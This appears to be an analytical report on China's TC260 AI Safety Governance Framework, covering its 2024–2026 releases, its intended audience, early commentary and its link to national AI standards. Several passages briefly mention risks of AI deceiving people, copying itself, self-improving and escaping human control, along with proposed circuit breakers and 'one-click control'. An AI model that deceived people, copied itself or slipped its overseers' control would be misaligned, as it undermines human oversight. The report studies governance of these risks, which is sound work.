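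Two days after the release, TC260 helped to organise a separate meeting on standards in Guangzhou, with more than 150 participants. SESEC's *China Launches Cybersecurity Week* (2024) wrongly describes this meeting as the opening ceremony of the whole campaign. Guo Tao, the deputy head of Gao's bureau, gave the main speech. He mentioned AI as one of several fields that needed standards and wanted China to promote its standards abroad. The main new item was a programme to raise data security standards, with Huawei and Alibaba Cloud among its first ten pilot organisations. TC260 had released the Framework at the main forum rather than at this specialist meeting, which suggests that it wanted attention from beyond the standards community.

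### Did TC260 write for foreign or Chinese readers?

Commentators disagree about the Framework's main audience, and Sheehan and Singer say the answer affects how to read it. If China wrote it mainly for foreigners, people should read it first as diplomacy. If China wrote it mainly for Chinese officials and companies, it is more likely to show what Chinese experts really think about AI risks and which standards and rules will come next.

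Several early readers thought the Framework had an international purpose. Geopolitechs headlined its analysis on the day of the release "China Unveils AI Safety Governance Framework to Lead Global Standards". Two days later, Trivium China wrote that China was "stepping up its thought leadership" on AI. SESEC described the Framework as a neutral "toolbox" that other countries could adapt to their own needs.

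The Framework's text suggests that TC260 wanted foreign readers. In the first paragraph, TC260 gives the purpose as implementing the Global AI Governance Initiative and promoting consensus among governments, international organisations and others. The official English translation also suggests this, since TC260 doesn't seem to translate everything. SESEC's notice on the draft standards system of January 2025, for example, provides only a Chinese original.

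This evidence is weaker than it looks, because TC260's list of those who should reach a consensus also includes companies, research institutes and individuals, most of whom could be Chinese. An English text also helps foreign companies that do business in China, not only foreign governments. SESEC writes for European companies and standards bodies that need to follow Chinese rules.

The Framework's contents suggest that it was meant mostly for a domestic audience. International cooperation is the last of the ten governance measures, and none of the 35 guidelines is for foreign governments. Chinese officials also had a new reason to want such a document, because in July 2024 the Party's Central Committee had called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025). The Framework does not mention that decision, but it came out less than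 two months later, when ministries and regulators had to work out what the decision required of them.

In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer concluded that Framework 2.0 was mainly for domestic readers. They thought that it allowed China to lead by example abroad, but did not prepare the ground for any specific international agreement. They gave three main reasons:

- China released it at Cybersecurity Week, which they call "a thoroughly domestic event".
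- China did not save it for the UN General Assembly a week later, where it presented a different AI initiative.
- The first version had already led to Chinese standards.

Both reasons apply equally to 2024, the second because the same thing happened that year. On 23 September 2024, two weeks after the release in Guangzhou, Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke at the UN's Summit of the Future. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reports that he announced a plan there to help developing countries build AI capacity. The plan also supported common international frameworks for assessing AI risks, so the Framework would have fitted the occasion well.

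The third reason is harder to apply to version 1.0. Nobody could cite a record of new standards on the day TC260 published it, and the record since then is less clear than Sheehan and Singer suggest.

Their judgement is still probably right for 2024, though diplomacy played a larger part then than in later years. TC260 cited the Initiative as the reason for version 1.0 but did not mention it in the preface to Framework 3.0. Geopolitechs sees the opposite trend, from "a domestic focus to an international presence", which is hard to reconcile with its own 2024 headline.

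### What the first readers noticed

Most early readers abroad were specialists who focused on what their clients or subscribers needed. MLex, which covers regulation for businesses, led with the proposals to manage AI systems by tier and to make AI services traceable. It pointed out that neither idea was entirely new. Developers already had to register with internet regulators before offering large models to the public, and TC260 had issued a guide to labelling AI-generated content in 2023.

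Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, found that the Framework covered three risks from the most advanced systems: misuse of AI in biology, misuse in cyberattacks, and AI becoming uncontrollable. It considered this "substantial treatment" for a Chinese standards body, but complained that few of the technical measures addressed these risks. It welcomed the calls for research on explainability, for sharing information about incidents, and for international standards.

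The complaint is fair for loss of control, where TC260 proposes only emergency measures in key sectors, and for cyberattacks, where it mainly proposes protecting the AI model itself. It is less fair for weapons, where TC260 proposes keeping sensitive data out of training, removing features that could be abused, and tracing end use.

Even on weapons, the Framework is poorly organised. Its closing table lists the exclusion of weapons data as a measure against poor training data and data leaks, but not against the misuse of weapons knowledge. A developer who looked up weapons in the table would therefore miss the measure that keeps this knowledge out of the model. TC260 also asks developers to test their products regularly for safety, but doesn't ask them to check whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

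In *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI (2024) compared the Framework with TC260's other work. In a February 2024 document, the committee had told providers of generative AI to watch for long-term risks, such as AI that deceives people or copies itself, but had set no concrete tests for them. The first draft of a national standard based on that document, released in May, did not specify these risks. The Framework then covered similar dangers at some length. Ng took this as a possible sign of how Chinese standards bodies were thinking, but warned that the dangers might not make it into the final standards. This was a sensible reading, because it is easy for a committee to include a risk in a voluntary document.

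Lawyers were more interested in what the Framework required. Haynes Boone's *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (2024), a law firm's note from November, calls the Framework "non-binding yet helpful guidance" and compares it with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. NIST's framework describes a process by which an organisation can find, measure and manage its own risks, while TC260's lists the risks and suggests countermeasures for each.

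Non-binding guidance may also carry more weight in China, where TC260 works under a powerful regulator. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng made this point about Framework 3.0 in a state television interview (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Wen said that the document was not compulsory, but that regulators could use it as a yardstick (标尺) when supervising companies. A company that ignored it would break no law, but might have to justify its decision to regulators. Wen also expected companies that followed the guidance to earn more trust from customers. No regulator is known to have used version 1.0 in this way.

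### Did the Framework give rise to the standards?

Sheehan and Singer credit the first Framework with "driving the creation of domestic AI standards". Their main evidence is the draft AI Safety Standards System (V1.0), a plan of existing and future standards. TC260 invited comments on the draft from 26 January to 21 February 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025), TC260 intended the plan to support the Framework. The plan identified standards for each of the Framework's seven subclasses of risk, and an annex showed how the two documents corresponded.

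The plan also records how much work TC260 had done by then:

| Type of document | Published | In preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory national standards | 0 | 1 |
| Recommended national standards | 12 | 6 |
| Technical documents | 1 | 0 |
| Implementation guidelines | 3 | 1 |

TC260 can't have produced most of this in response to the Framework, which was less than five months old. Just turning the technical document on generative AI into a national standard took fourteen months, so most of the twelve published standards must have been finished or well advanced by September 2024.

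Work on the plan also began before the Framework came out. SESEC reports that drafting had already started when TC260's secretariat gave an update on the plan in June 2024. By the time SESEC wrote about the Framework, the plan had been through three rounds of public comment but was still at a preliminary stage, and TC260 was asking companies which standards they needed most urgently. The industry ministry, MIIT, had consulted the public on its own, broader plan for AI standards in January 2024.

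Labelling is another doubtful example. Sheehan and Singer mention the standards on labelling AI-generated content as a part of the plan that TC260 had since completed. But TC260 had published its first guide to labelling in 2023, and SESEC lists a labelling standard as already open for comment when it described the Framework. The CAC published draft rules on labelling on 14 September 2024, five days after the Framework was released, so it must have written them before then.

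The Framework probably helped to organise this programme of standards, but did not start it. The two documents' shared classification of risks is good evidence that they are closely connected. TC260 may have designed them together, in which case the classification could even have come from the standards project. The Framework calls for standards on particular subjects, such as secure development and ethical review, but does not mention a general plan.

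The Framework may have had more influence on which subjects TC260 added. Concordia AI notes that the draft plan of January 2025 included possible standards on loss of control and on the use of AI in cyberattacks. The Framework lists both risks, and the draft standard of May 2024 had not specified them. However, TC260 had mentioned similar risks in its February document, and the Central Committee's decision in July gave it another reason to address them.

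### The releases of 2025 and 2026

TC260 published both later versions at Cybersecurity Week, again on a Monday in mid-September.

| Version | Date | City | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 9 September 2024 | Guangzhou | Main forum |
| 2.0 | 15 September 2025 | Kunming | Main forum |
| 3.0 | 14 September 2026 | Jinan | Opening ceremony |

Framework 2.0 is a better example of a Framework leading to a standard. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five risk levels in the Framework's new grading scheme, from "low" to "extremely serious". Soon afterwards, TC260 called for experts to write a national standard on grading, although it may have planned the scheme and the standard together.

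The new version also partly addressed Concordia AI's complaint about loss of control. Sheehan and Singer report that it proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and called for humans to keep the final say at critical stages. TC260 also reorganized its guidelines by stage of an AI system's life, from development to use.

In 2026 officials announced the Framework at the opening ceremony of National Cybersecurity Publicity Week in Jinan, instead of at the forum. *2026年国家网络安全宣传周开幕式在山东济南举行* (萧 and 王, 2026) lists it first among the results announced there. The others included test results for AI tools in cybersecurity and a group of internet-connected cameras registered for a security label. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) names "the Chinese government" as the issuer, although the Framework's cover still has only TC260's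 name.

As in 2025, TC260 published the Chinese and English texts in one document of about 130 pages. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and asks whether the technology might develop faster than people can foresee or control. Preventing loss of control is now a guiding principle, which it was not in version 1.0.

Wen described three versions in three years as governance in "small, quick steps" (小步快跑). The pace suits a technology that changes quickly, and a guidance document is much easier to update than a national standard. But the release dates also follow the calendar of Cybersecurity Week, a publicity campaign, so TC260 may be updating the Framework each September partly to have something new to announce there.
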